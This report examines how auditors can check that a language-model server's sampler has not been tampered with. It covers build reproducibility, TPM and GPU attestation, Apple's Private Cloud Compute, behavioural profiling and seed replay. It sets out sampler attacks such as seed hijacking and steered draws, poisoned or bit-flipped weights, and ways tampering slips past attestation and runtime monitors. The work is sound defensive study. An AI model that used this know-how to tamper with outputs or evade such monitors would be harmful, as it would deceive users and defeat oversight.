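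It is harder to judge whether PyTorch and vLLM builds are reproducible. PyTorch's build instructions allow any version of the GCC compiler from 11.3.0 onwards, so two people can follow them correctly and get different files. vLLM builds its packages in Docker containers, which can fix the versions of the compiler and other tools. Fixing these versions makes identical files easier to produce but doesn't guarantee them. vLLM's build documentation doesn't mention signing the packages or comparing them with an independent rebuild.

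vLLM also publishes container images on Docker Hub, and its release token can upload images, delete them and manage their tags. A tag is only a label that can later refer to a different image. An operator should therefore select an image by its hash, which always identifies the same content. vLLM's documentation advises limiting the token to the release pipeline and keeping it away from the machines that build the software, so that a compromised build step cannot use it to publish.

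Without waiting for either project to improve its releases, an operator can choose a reviewed commit, fix the versions of all the build tools, and compile the code on two separately managed machines. A first build of PyTorch takes 30 to 60 minutes, by the project's estimate. If the hashes match, tampering confined to one machine is unlikely, and the operator can sign the result with their own key. If they differ, the operator first has to rule out dates, paths and other harmless causes, which could take far longer than the builds. Starting both machines from the same container image would make a match more likely, but any tampering in that image's compiler would then affect both builds.

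## Attesting the machine and the software it loaded

An operator can publish a clean build of an inference server and then run something else. Attestation lets an outsider check for this. A hardware component signs a report of the software the machine loaded, and the outsider compares it with the hashes of the published build. The report supports a claim about sampling only if it covers everything that can influence a draw.

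### From the root of trust to the quote

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private key and a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Cloud providers often offer a virtual TPM, which works the same way but depends on the provider's own systems. Attestation with a TPM takes five steps:

1. When the machine starts, a small piece of fixed code, the root of trust, computes the hash of the next program and sends this hash, the measurement, to the TPM. That program then measures the one after it, and so on. This process is known as measured boot.
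2. The TPM adds each measurement to a register.
3. The verifier, who wants to check the machine, sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. The result is the quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key. It then compares the register values with reference values for software it trusts.

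In step 2, the TPM updates the register by the rule

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. A toy version shows what this achieves. Replace the hash with "multiply the old value by 10, add the measurement, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97", and start the register at 0.

| What the machine loads | Measurements | Register after each step |
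|---|---|---|
| Expected software | 5, 8, 3 | 5, 58, 1 |
| Second program changed | 5, 9, 3 | 5, 59, 11 |
| First two programs swapped | 8, 5, 3 | 8, 85, 77 |

A tampered program cannot hide its own measurement, because an earlier program recorded it before the tampered one started. It can only add more measurements. Under the toy rule, an intruder could turn 11 back into the expected 1 by recording a false measurement of 85, but with a real 256-bit hash, finding such a value would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

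The final register value doesn't show which program changed, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. Measured boot does not stop a tampered program from starting, but a separate mechanism, secure boot, blocks software that lacks an approved signature.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a quote from a clean start and sending it after installing different software. But the operator could still produce fresh quotes on one clean server and answer customers from another. To rule this out, the attested software creates an encryption key and includes the key's hash in the quote, and the customer encrypts the prompt with that key. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes software that Google released in June 2026 for such a connection between customers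 and inference servers.

No lower layer can attest to the root of trust. Opaque Gateway, an open documentation project, states that anyone who relies on a root of trust must therefore trust it without attestation. Roots of trust can also have ordinary bugs. A 2026 Google Cloud security notice reports a flaw in the TPM 2.0 reference code that affects every published revision. An auditor should therefore check the TPM's software version before relying on its quotes.

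### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A TPM quote describes how a machine started, but the cloud provider's staff might still alter the sampler in memory afterwards. A confidential virtual machine makes this harder because the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep the provider's software out. The processor also signs its own report of what the virtual machine loaded. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV. Neither stops code inside the virtual machine, such as a compromised library, from changing the sampler.

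Large language models usually run on GPUs, which need their own protection. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper chips and planned it for the next generation, Blackwell. By June 2026, Google offered confidential virtual machines with one type of Blackwell GPU as a preview. It had also made Hopper GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, a service that prevents even the software's operator from accessing the data it processes. Lugani and Narjala add that Confidential Space customers can have Intel, rather than Google, verify the attestation.

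The GPU produces a separate report. According to a developer's question on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the verifier generates a nonce, obtains signed measurements from the GPU through its driver, checks the GPU's certificate and the signature, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Intel describes a combined arrangement in which its own service checks the processor's report and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's.

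The GPU report covers much less than an auditor of the sampler needs. The developer found measurements of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. According to a wiki page of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, NVIDIA publishes reference values for items such as GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network-card firmware and switch firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns, including the two version numbers and whether the measurements and the nonce match.

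None of these items identifies vLLM, PyTorch or the kernels that generate random numbers and pick tokens. The inference server sends those kernels to the GPU at runtime. A valid GPU report can therefore show a genuine card running a known driver even if the card is also running a tampered sampling kernel. The auditor has to use the virtual machine's measurements to check the kernels.

GPU attestation can also fail without tampering. NVIDIA describes a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels on Hopper GPUs. The repair changes the card's measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails on a card that works normally. An operator should rule out such causes before treating a mismatch as an attack.

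### What the measurement must cover

For a claim about sampling, the measurements must include five components, several of which can sit outside the virtual machine's stored image.

| Component | What has to be measured | What an omission can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler library | Every file the server process can load, including plugins and .pth files | Steered draws, altered probabilities |
| GPU kernels | Compiled kernels, saved copies on disk, and the compiler if the server generates kernels itself | Steered draws, altered probabilities |
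| Configuration | Settings files, start-up options and environment variables | A constant seed, changed filters, an added plugin |
| Seed path | The code that obtains the seed, and its fallbacks | A predictable generator |
| Watermark code | The code that builds the green lists, and a fingerprint of the key it uses | Green lists that do not match the detector's |

Suppose a provider publishes a virtual-machine image with clean copies of the operating system, PyTorch and vLLM, and the register reaches the expected value of 1 from the toy example. The server reads its settings from a separate file after it starts. On one machine, the file tells the start-up program to get a long random seed from the operating system. On another, an intruder has changed it so that vLLM uses seed 0.

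Both machines loaded the same image, so both registers contain 1. Each machine signs the verifier's fresh nonce with a genuine key, and both quotes pass every check, even though anyone who knows vLLM's defaults knows the second machine's seed.

The provider can close this gap by having the image's start-up program measure the settings file before vLLM reads it. If the original file has the measurement 4 and the changed file 6, the toy register becomes 14 on the first machine and 16 on the second. The verifier then also needs a reference value for the approved settings. The seed should stay out of the published file and come from a source that the host of the confidential virtual machine cannot control.

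Keeping settings outside the image is normal practice. Red Hat documents a mechanism, initdata, that supplies certificates, keys and a policy file to a confidential workload when it starts, so operators don't have to build a new image for each change. Code stored outside the image can create the same gap. If a server keeps its compiled GPU kernels on a writable disk and the measurement covers only the image, an altered kernel can survive a restart without changing the quote.

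A measurement is also useless if nobody checks it. Constellation, software from Edgeless Systems for running clusters of confidential machines, lets its users choose which measurements a machine must match. By default it enforces only stable values from the infrastructure or from Constellation. It does not enforce values that the cloud provider controls and nobody can reproduce, because these may change and the user would then have to update the settings by hand. An auditor should ask for the list of enforced values, since the quote does not include it.

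NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* could be a starting point for an audit record. It has rows for the server, its processor and the GPU, and columns for the deployed configuration and the party that supplies the evidence. An auditor could add a row for each of the five components above.

You et al. recommend seeding the watermark from a quantum generator with hardware attestation and leaving the rest of the inference software unchanged. The attestation would then cover only the seed path, not the code that boosts the target words in their own attack.

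### Why a matching quote can mislead

Attestation does not detect a backdoor that is part of the official release. A server that loaded version 5.6.1 of the XZ library would have reported exactly the measurement expected for that release. The quote would have become useful only after Freund discovered the backdoor, when an operator who had kept old quotes and measurement logs could have searched them for machines that had loaded the library.

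Reference values must come from a source the operator does not control. If the operator supplies both the server and the expected hash, a match shows only that the server runs the file the operator chose. A customer can learn more if outsiders can examine that file or reproduce it from public source code. For the GPU driver, NVIDIA generates the reference values during its driver and VBIOS builds and hosts them itself, according to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service. A match therefore shows that the software is NVIDIA's release, but not what that release does.

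Load-time measurement also does not detect later changes in memory, such as a plugin replacing the random-number function of a running Python server. Some systems forbid new machine code after start-up, but this ban does not stop the plugin, because the Python interpreter treats functions as data. A server that generates GPU kernels as it runs also needs either an exception to the ban or kernels compiled in advance.

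Attestation does not detect an operator choosing a seed for the output it gives, because the seed is data and not part of the measured software. With any seed, the answer still comes from approved code with a valid quote. The software could reject outside seeds and draw its own, but the operator could still resubmit the prompt until a suitable answer appeared. Preventing this requires a rule that ties each request to one seed before anyone sees the output.

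Someone who extracts a machine's signing key through a physical attack can produce valid reports for software that the machine never loaded. In October 2025, academic researchers published attacks, including TEE.fail, that undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs control of the server's system software and physical access to connect equipment to its memory. Intel and AMD responded that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

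A remote intruder or the author of a compromised library normally lacks this access, so attestation remains useful against them. An operator with its own data centre has it, and may be the party the customer wants to check. The problem is smaller if the operator rents machines from a separate cloud provider, because it then cannot touch the hardware. The customer still has to trust that the two companies do not work together.

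### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run language models for iPhones, iPads and Macs on its own servers. PCC is designed mainly to protect users' data, but its design also limits tampering with the sampler. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor, loads the list, and nothing can change it while the server runs. The system also blocks the creation of new machine code and has no remote shell or debugging tools.

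Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public log that only allows additions. Before sending a prompt, a user's device encrypts the prompt's key only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. If Apple installed a server build with a tampered sampler, devices would not send it prompts unless Apple added the build to the log, and nobody could later remove that entry without detection.

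Apple can log a release before publishing the software, but it promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. Outsiders may therefore have only the hash of a release for weeks while devices already accept it. They could still find a tampered sampler once the image is published, and Apple could not deny having released it.

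To examine a release, researchers can use tools that Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. They can check the log for consistency, download the binaries, start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, run demonstration models and modify or debug the software. For sampling, this gives the following results:

| Question | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|
| Does the server run a published release? | Yes, if the hardware and its keys are sound |
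| What does the sampler do? | Researchers can analyse the binaries and test the sampler with demonstration models |
| Where do the seeds come from? | Researchers can trace the software path, but a virtual machine on a Mac does not test the production server's entropy source |
| Can someone replace the sampler's code at runtime? | Researchers can look for ways around the protections |
| Did the operator select the seed for this answer? | The release and the quote do not show this |

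Analysing the sampler takes considerable work, because Apple publishes complete binaries but only part of the source code. Apple also says that each request from a device includes "inferencing parameters" along with the prompt. These are inputs to the attested software, so the measurement of the code does not determine their values. If they include a seed, a researcher also has to examine the device's software.

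Server settings need the same attention. A contents list of Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services whose configuration can be updated at runtime. The appendix's title doesn't indicate whether any of that configuration affects sampling. An auditor would have to trace each setting in the binaries and check whether the attestation report includes its value or only the code that reads it.

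To guard against physical attackers, Apple photographs the components of each PCC server at high resolution before sealing it, checks the server again at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. It also hides the user's identity from the system that distributes requests, so an attacker who compromises one server cannot direct a chosen person's requests to it. This makes it harder to tamper with a single user's answers. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examined the controls over the system that prepares PCC servers, covering the year to April 30, 2026. This audit supports trust in the machines but does not test the sampler.

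Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple, or someone who had stolen the keys, certified a false machine, that machine could report any measurement in the log.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding models. The new version runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, and uses Google's Titan security chip. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* partly answers the objection about keys. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of the Google hardware in the system.

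Apple promises to publish all the binaries for this version too, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Access to those servers could let a researcher test the sampler on the real GPU and entropy source, which a virtual machine on a Mac cannot provide. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also developed an open-source version of the host software, which outsiders can inspect.

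When Apple announced the extension, it was still phasing in the protections during a summer preview and planned to update its security guide later in the year. Apple did not repeat the earlier ban on generating machine code at runtime in the announcement. An auditor of the sampler should find out early whether the ban still applies, because inference software for NVIDIA GPUs often compiles kernels after it starts.

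### TrustSeed: attestation by behaviour

A server can also attest a model by running it and reporting the result. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for models on small devices, where hashing all the weights takes too long. Its "seed" selects temporary changes to the model's weights and is unrelated to the sampler's seed.

The verifier sends a random token and a secret seed to a protected area of the device's processor. That area uses the seed to change a random set of weights, and the device runs the changed model once on the token. The protected area then hashes the model's last-hidden-layer activations and output probabilities. The verifier makes the same changes to a trusted copy and compares the hashes. Because the changes differ every time, an attacker cannot compute the correct hashes in advance. The device reverses the changes afterwards.

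Alsharkawy and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa and two sizes of GPT-2, all small by current standards. They used three attacks on the weights:

- Flipping a few carefully chosen bits. A single bit was enough to raise GPT-2 Medium's perplexity from 37.7 to 7.32 × 10⁴⁴.
- Training the model on poisoned data, so that it gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appeared.
- Editing 2% of GPT-2 XL's weights for the same purpose.

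TrustSeed detected all three. On a desktop computer with a powerful GPU, it was up to 127 times faster than hashing the whole model.

The method reliably detects single-bit changes only in the chosen bits, though the abstract makes the claim more broadly. When Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of one random weight, the detection rate was about 70%, and it reached 100% with seven flips. These rates are consistent, because if each flip had an independent 30% chance of going unnoticed, all seven would go unnoticed only about twice in 10,000 tests. Exact hashes can also cause false alarms because different GPUs can round the same calculation differently, so the verifier may need to match the device's hardware and software closely.

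TrustSeed would not detect a changed sampler, because its comparison stops at the output probabilities, before the draw. An attacker who makes the generator predictable, selects the seed or steers the draw leaves the model's activations and probabilities unchanged, so the hash stays the same. Altering the probabilities could change the hash, but only if it happened before the protected area read them. Code that boosts target words after that, just before the draw, would go undetected. Alsharkawy and colleagues limited their threat model to changed weights and did not test any attack on the sampler.

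A verifier could extend the method by also sending a sampling seed and including the chosen tokens in the hash. In the three-token example (A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2), a substitute generator that ignored the seed would pick the expected token with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and would match ten tokens in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. But a program that steered one draw in 100 would leave all ten tokens unchanged about 90% of the time. A more sophisticated program could detect the test and use the original sampler until it ended, because ordinary requests do not come with temporary changes to the weights.

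## Profiling the sampler while it runs

Attestation covers the code a machine loaded, but a plugin can replace a function in memory afterwards. An operator can look for such changes by monitoring the running server if they know how an untampered sampler behaves.

### What an honest generator needs

A PRNG computes each random number r from the seed and a counter that marks its position in the stream:

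r = f(seed, counter)

The sampler needs the token probabilities to turn r into a token, but the generator does not. An honest generator therefore follows three rules:

1. For each token, it produces as many random numbers as the sampling method requires.
2. It never reads the token probabilities or the logits.
3. After start-up, it loads no new libraries, opens no unexpected files and makes no network connections.

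The second rule is the most useful, because nobody can steer a draw without information about the probabilities. *Seed Hijacking* lists access to the final probabilities among the attack's requirements. The attack has to read them however little it changes the text. In the earlier example of one steered draw in 100, the auditor needed about 62,500 answers to detect the change from the text. With a complete record of memory reads, the auditor would need only one forbidden read.

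The first rule catches only tampering that changes the number of draws. The algorithm in *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, by You and colleagues, draws an extra random number at each position to decide whether to boost the target words. With inverse transform sampling, this makes two draws per token instead of one. Other tampering code could decide without using the PRNG, so a normal count is only weak evidence that the sampler is intact.

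| Tampering | Number of draws | Reads the probabilities? | New library, file or network access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable generator | Normal | No | Not necessarily |
| Selected seed | Normal | No | No |
| Steered draw | Can be normal | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Altered probabilities | Can be normal | Yes, and changes them | Not necessarily |

A predictable generator can have the same profile as an untampered one, because it can run the same instructions with a seed that somebody else knows. Selecting a seed also leaves the sampler's profile unchanged. If the operator generates ten full answers and delivers one, the server does ten times the work, and a monitor could look for this by comparing the number of tokens generated with the number delivered. For a one-token decision, though, the operator can compute the probabilities once and try different seeds with them on another machine,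 which adds no work on the server.

### Honest variation

The correct number of draws depends on the sampler and sometimes on the text. llama.cpp normally uses one random number per token, but skips the draw when top-p leaves a single candidate. In the program code that Mächtle and colleagues generated, the share of practically certain tokens averaged 24.4%, with a standard deviation of 23.8 percentage points.

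They had switched top-p off for this measurement, so llama.cpp still drew a number at those positions. With top-p on, it would skip at least that many draws, so a code answer of average length (574 tokens) would use at least 140 fewer draws than it has tokens. The auditor should therefore expect one draw for each position with more than one remaining candidate. Mächtle and colleagues recorded the filtered probabilities by adding a read-only hook to llama.cpp, and an auditor could do the same. Because the hook reads the probabilities, the monitor has to list it as an exception to the second rule.

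Other samplers have different patterns:

- On most CPUs, vLLM takes one seed from PyTorch for every request in the batch and then a replacement for each request that has its own seed. A batch of eight requests, three of them seeded, uses eleven numbers from PyTorch to produce eight tokens.
- vLLM's exponential form uses one number per vocabulary entry, but a single call can fill the array for the whole batch.
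- FlashInfer's rejection sampling needs more numbers when it rejects more candidates, so it has no fixed count per token.

Untampered software can also appear to break the third rule. On AMD GPUs, vLLM may load its fast sampling library only when it first needs it, and loading it can trigger compilation. If this fails, vLLM replaces its own sampling function in memory with the PyTorch version. A monitor that looks for replaced functions would raise an alarm, even though vLLM is designed to do this. Before recording a baseline, an operator should send warm-up requests that use each combination of settings. The operator should also keep a separate baseline for each sampler.

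### What the monitoring tools can see

Four kinds of tools can profile the sampler while it runs. Call tracing records when a program calls chosen functions. System-call monitoring records requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. On Linux, it often uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system when an event occurs. Hardware performance counters, which are circuits in the processor, count events such as executed instructions and cache misses. GPU profilers record which kernels ran and for how long.

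| Tool | Useful for | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call tracing | Number of calls, their arguments and the code that made them | Functions the operator did not choose, and work inside a GPU kernel | Grows with the number of traced calls |
| System-call monitoring | Files, network connections, new processes and libraries | Reads from memory the process already holds | Usually low, because sampling needs few system calls |
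| Performance counters | Unusual amounts of work on the CPU | Which data the code read, and work on the GPU | Low for totals, higher for frequent readings |
| GPU profiler | Extra kernels and changes in kernel time | Why a kernel read its data | Low for basic timing, high for detailed measurements |

How much tracing slows the server depends on where the operator places the trace. Suppose each recorded call takes 1 microsecond, and a token takes 12.6 milliseconds (ms), as in *Seed Hijacking*. One record per token would add 0.008% to the time per token. Recording each of 150,000 random numbers separately would add 150 ms, so each token would take about 13 times as long.

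None of these tools directly checks the second rule. The probabilities are already in the server's memory, so reading them requires no system call. An auditor can run a test copy under a tool that records every memory access, but this is usually too slow for production. Tampered code may also behave normally during the test, as the XZ backdoor did under some debugging tools.

A compromised library in the server process may be able to disable a monitor running in the same process, so the operator should run the monitor outside that process. An intruder with full control of the machine could still falsify the monitor's records. If the operator is the suspect, an outside auditor also needs evidence that the monitor ran unaltered, such as an attestation that covers the monitor's software.

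### How the GPU hides the sampler

CPU-side tools can record that the server started a GPU kernel, but not what the kernel did. When vLLM samples with exponential noise, one operation fills an array with the noise and a later one combines it with the probabilities. If these run as separate kernels, a GPU profiler can distinguish them. An untampered noise kernel does not need to read the probabilities.

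Newer samplers combine the two steps. In the February 2026 copy of vLLM's new core, a single kernel reads the logits, computes the noise and finds the best candidate in each block of 1,024 vocabulary entries. The *gumbel_sampling_fused_gpu* function in Modular's inference software also adds the noise and picks the token in one kernel launch. These kernels need the logits to pick a token, so an auditor cannot object to them reading the logits.

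*FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and combines sampling with the matrix multiplication that produces the logits. Its kernel splits the vocabulary into tiles, adds Gumbel noise to the logits on the chip, and keeps only the best candidate from each tile. A second step picks the overall winner. The full list of logits never reaches the GPU's main memory, so there is no stored probability vector to monitor. The method reduced the time per token by up to 10% in vLLM, so operators have a reason to adopt it even though it makes the sampler harder to observe.

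For a combined kernel, the second rule means that its code may compute the noise from the seed, the position and the token's index, but not from the logits. The auditor has to check this in the compiled kernel. The profiler can then help confirm that the server launches the expected kernels in the expected order. A kernel's name is not enough to identify it, since a tampered kernel can have the same name.

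Moving the sampler to the CPU would make it easier to trace. Ruiz and colleagues cite a system called SIMPLE that does this for speed. The server would still have to transfer the logits or a filtered list from the GPU, and the auditor would still have to trust the code that prepared them.

### Can timing reveal an extra read?

Code that steers a draw has to do extra work, which takes time. A vocabulary of 150,000 entries at 4 bytes each is 0.6 megabytes. An NVIDIA H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, so one extra pass over the vocabulary takes at least 0.18 µs.

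A measurement by Ruiz and colleagues suggests that the slowdown is larger in practice. When their kernel wrote all the logits to memory, it ran 0.9% slower for a batch of one, although they had estimated only 0.05% from memory traffic. The language model had about 152,000 vocabulary entries, and its final matrix occupied about 1.24 gigabytes. A B200 GPU needs at least 156 µs to read that matrix, so a 0.9% slowdown adds at least 1.4 µs.

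Whether an auditor can detect such delays depends on how much token times normally vary. *Seed Hijacking* timed GPT-2 on an RTX 3090 GPU, and its percentages imply that with the ordinary PRNG the slowest 5% of tokens took at least 13.4 ms, compared with a median of 12.58 ms. If the times followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 0.48 ms. The average over n tokens would then have a standard error of 0.48/√n ms, so a delay of d ms per token would reach five standard errors after (5 × 0.48/d)² tokens.

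| Extra pass over 150,000 entries | Added time | Share of 12.6 ms | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the H100's full memory speed | 0.18 µs | 0.0014% | 180 million |
| At the cost estimated from *FlashSampling* | 1.4 µs | 0.011% | 3 million |
| In a separate GPU kernel, if starting it takes 5 µs | 5 µs | 0.04% | 230,000 |
| On one CPU core, at 1 nanosecond per entry | 150 µs | 1.2% | 260 |

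These figures are optimistic because they assume independent token times and an exactly known baseline. A baseline error of 0.1%, or 12.6 µs, is larger than the first three delays, and collecting more tokens does not remove it.

Ordinary operation causes much larger shifts in timing. In tests by Ruiz and colleagues, the median time per token for Qwen3-8B rose from 3.91 to 5.01 ms as the number of simultaneous requests increased from 1 to 64. They also found large differences between machines with the same type of GPU. Compiling the standard sampler with torch.compile made the combined matrix multiplication and sampling 5% to 17% faster. Only the slow pass on the CPU would probably stand out, and only if the auditor compared the same build on the same machine under the same load.

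The attacker may not need a full pass. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* sets top-k to 50, so the filtered list contains only 50 tokens. Reading it would take about 0.05 µs at the CPU speed assumed above. By comparison, the XZ backdoor added half a second to a failed login.

Timing the sampling kernel separately is more promising because it excludes most of the model's computation. If a sampling kernel takes 50 µs with a standard deviation of 1 µs, an extra 1.4 µs per launch would reach five standard errors after 13 launches. Ruiz and colleagues used NVIDIA's CUPTI profiling interface for such measurements on single GPUs, after 25 warm-up runs. If the tampering uses a separate kernel, the profiler can list the extra launch without a statistical test.

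A change in kernel time still does not prove tampering. Ruiz and colleagues tried a variant with faster, less exact logarithm and division functions. Its samples failed a statistical test against the correct distribution (p = 0.0004, with 10 million samples), while the standard version passed. They rejected the variant, but a less careful developer might have released it. An auditor would then find a different running time and a biased sampler, even though no one had tampered with it.

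### Performance counters in malware detection

The best evidence on performance counters comes from malware detection. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) describes them as low-overhead, detailed and difficult for attackers to falsify, because they are part of the processor. However, *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) reports that reading them normally interrupts the monitored program. It also found that reading them more often and tracking more types of events can improve detection, so better detection adds overhead.

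One common design trains a classifier on known malware, on the assumption that all malware in a family behaves similarly even if the code differs. No comparable collection of tampered samplers exists to train on. An anomaly detector, which learns a program's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, suits this problem better because the operator can record how a clean build behaves. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) cites what is probably the closest parallel, earlier work that used counters to check program integrity and detect malicious firmware.

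*On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) reports that new malware can easily reverse-engineer and evade such classifiers. One response is to switch between several detectors so that an attacker cannot adapt to a single one. The paper describes an optimised switching strategy that caught more than 45% of the malware an earlier switching system had missed, and more than 30% of the evasive malware it had missed. If the earlier system missed 20 evasive samples out of 100, the optimised one could still miss nearly 14.

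These percentages leave out false alarms, which matter more on a busy service. Suppose a detector catches 90% of tampered answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 10 answers in a million are tampered with, the detector raises 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The operator would need a second check before acting on any alarm.

For a sampler on the CPU, the operator should count events only while the random-number function runs. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 4 billion multiplications per token, which takes at least 250 million instructions if each instruction does 16 multiplications. An extra pass over a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, at three instructions per entry, would add only 450,000 instructions, or 0.2%. The random-number function usually needs dozens of instructions, so the same pass would stand out in a count of that function alone. The baseline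 has to allow for regular peaks, because common versions of the Mersenne Twister recompute their whole state after every 624 outputs.

No published work appears to evaluate counters or call tracing on a tampered sampler. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You et al.) names PRNG call-pattern monitoring as a possible defence but does not test any behavioural monitoring of the inference server. An operator would have to measure the error rates on a spare server, using a clean build and a test build that deliberately reads the probabilities. If 3,000 independent clean answers produce no false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. At a million answers a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 false alarms daily.

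### Fixing the draws in advance

An operator can enforce the second rule instead of monitoring it. A separate process generates the random numbers for a request before the model computes any probabilities, so the numbers cannot depend on them. The process receives a request number but not the prompt, and writes the random numbers to memory that the inference server can read but not change. If it supplied each number on demand instead, a compromised sampler could send it the probabilities, and it could choose the number based on them.

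*Seed Hijacking* happened to store its quantum generator's numbers before running the model, so the generator could not have adapted them to the model's probabilities. An ordinary secure PRNG running in a separate process would also be unable to adapt its numbers to those probabilities.

With the inverse transform, the method needs to store only 2,000 numbers for a 2,000-token answer, or 16 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. The exponential form would need about 2.4 gigabytes for the same answer with a vocabulary of 150,000 entries. The separate process can instead fix only the seed and starting position, which total 16 bytes for PyTorch's Philox, and let the GPU generate the numbers from them. The auditor then has to check the GPU code that does this, since it could substitute other numbers.

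Each random number should belong to a fixed position in the text. If the sampler skips a draw, that number goes unused, and later tokens still get their intended numbers. vLLM's new core already computes its noise from the position, so it would fit this design. Rejection sampling needs a separate stream of random numbers for each position, because the number of attempts is unknown in advance.

This design prevents the generator from steering draws, but a compromised sampler can ignore the numbers it receives and use others, even while logging the correct ones. The design also doesn't protect against altered probabilities, because the sampler would apply a correct number to a changed distribution.

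Someone can still predict the random numbers if they know the separate process's seed or can read the stored numbers, so the operator should generate the numbers shortly before use and restrict access to them.

Someone who knows or guesses the prompt can still prepare several sets of numbers, run the model with each and keep the set that gives the preferred answer. To prevent this, the operator has to commit to one set before the prompt arrives, for example by giving the customer its hash, and must not resubmit the prompt under a new request number.

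## Replaying outputs with a recorded seed

If an operator records the seed behind each answer, an auditor can recompute the random draws on a trusted machine and check whether they produce the same tokens. This tests the sampler's actual output, so it can expose a compromised sampler that passed every check on its code.

A known seed leaves the server very little freedom. In the three-token example (A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2), a ten-token answer could be any of 59,049 texts, and an auditor without the seed can't rule any of them out. With the seed, the auditor knows all ten draws, and only one text fits them, apart from rounding differences.

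The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position based on the tokens the server actually wrote. The auditor then repeats each draw. Generating the text again would be less useful, because a single different token would change the context for everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues note that a single pass over finished text often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as generation does.

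### Scoring a mismatch

Two machines can honestly choose different tokens when rounding tips a near tie. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how large each mismatch is. Their score, Token-DiFR, applies to the Gumbel-max method:

δ = (z(v) + T × g(v)) − (z(c) + T × g(c))

Here z is a token's logit, T is the temperature, and g is the Gumbel noise that the auditor recomputes from the seed. c is the token the server claims to have drawn, and v is the token with the largest total on the auditor's machine. The score is 0 if c and v are the same token.

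At a temperature of 1, the exponential draws from the first section (0.9, 0.3 and 0.7) give these scores:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the server claims this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.61 | 0.105 | 1.715 | 0.589 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.204 | 2.304 | 0 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.357 | 1.047 | 1.257 |

If someone steered the draw to C, the score would be 1.257, far more than rounding normally causes. If A's noise had been 0.690 instead, A's total would have been 2.300. An honest server could then have picked A because of a tiny rounding error, and the score would have been only 0.004.

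For the inverse transform, Karvonen and colleagues treat the recomputed draw u as slightly uncertain and calculate the probability that it falls within the claimed token's interval. If u is 0.505 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and A's interval ends where B's begins, at 0.5, then B's likelihood is 0.69 and A's is 0.31, so the auditor should accept either token. If u is 0.62, A's likelihood is practically zero.

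A token that top-k or top-p removed on the auditor's machine gets an infinite score, which the auditor replaces with a fixed maximum. An infinite score doesn't prove tampering, because rounding can make the auditor's filter remove a token that the filter kept during generation. This happened to about 4 or 5 in 10,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 8B generated without tampering.

### Match rates and detection

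Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 chat prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The verifier ran vLLM on one H200 GPU. They varied the answering server's hardware, software or settings and counted how often it chose the same token as the verifier:

| Answering server | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the verifier | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
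| Four H200 GPUs sharing the model | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of over 98% therefore doesn't hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B on every honest setup. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and rounding can change which parts. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the lower rates came from this design or from the software.

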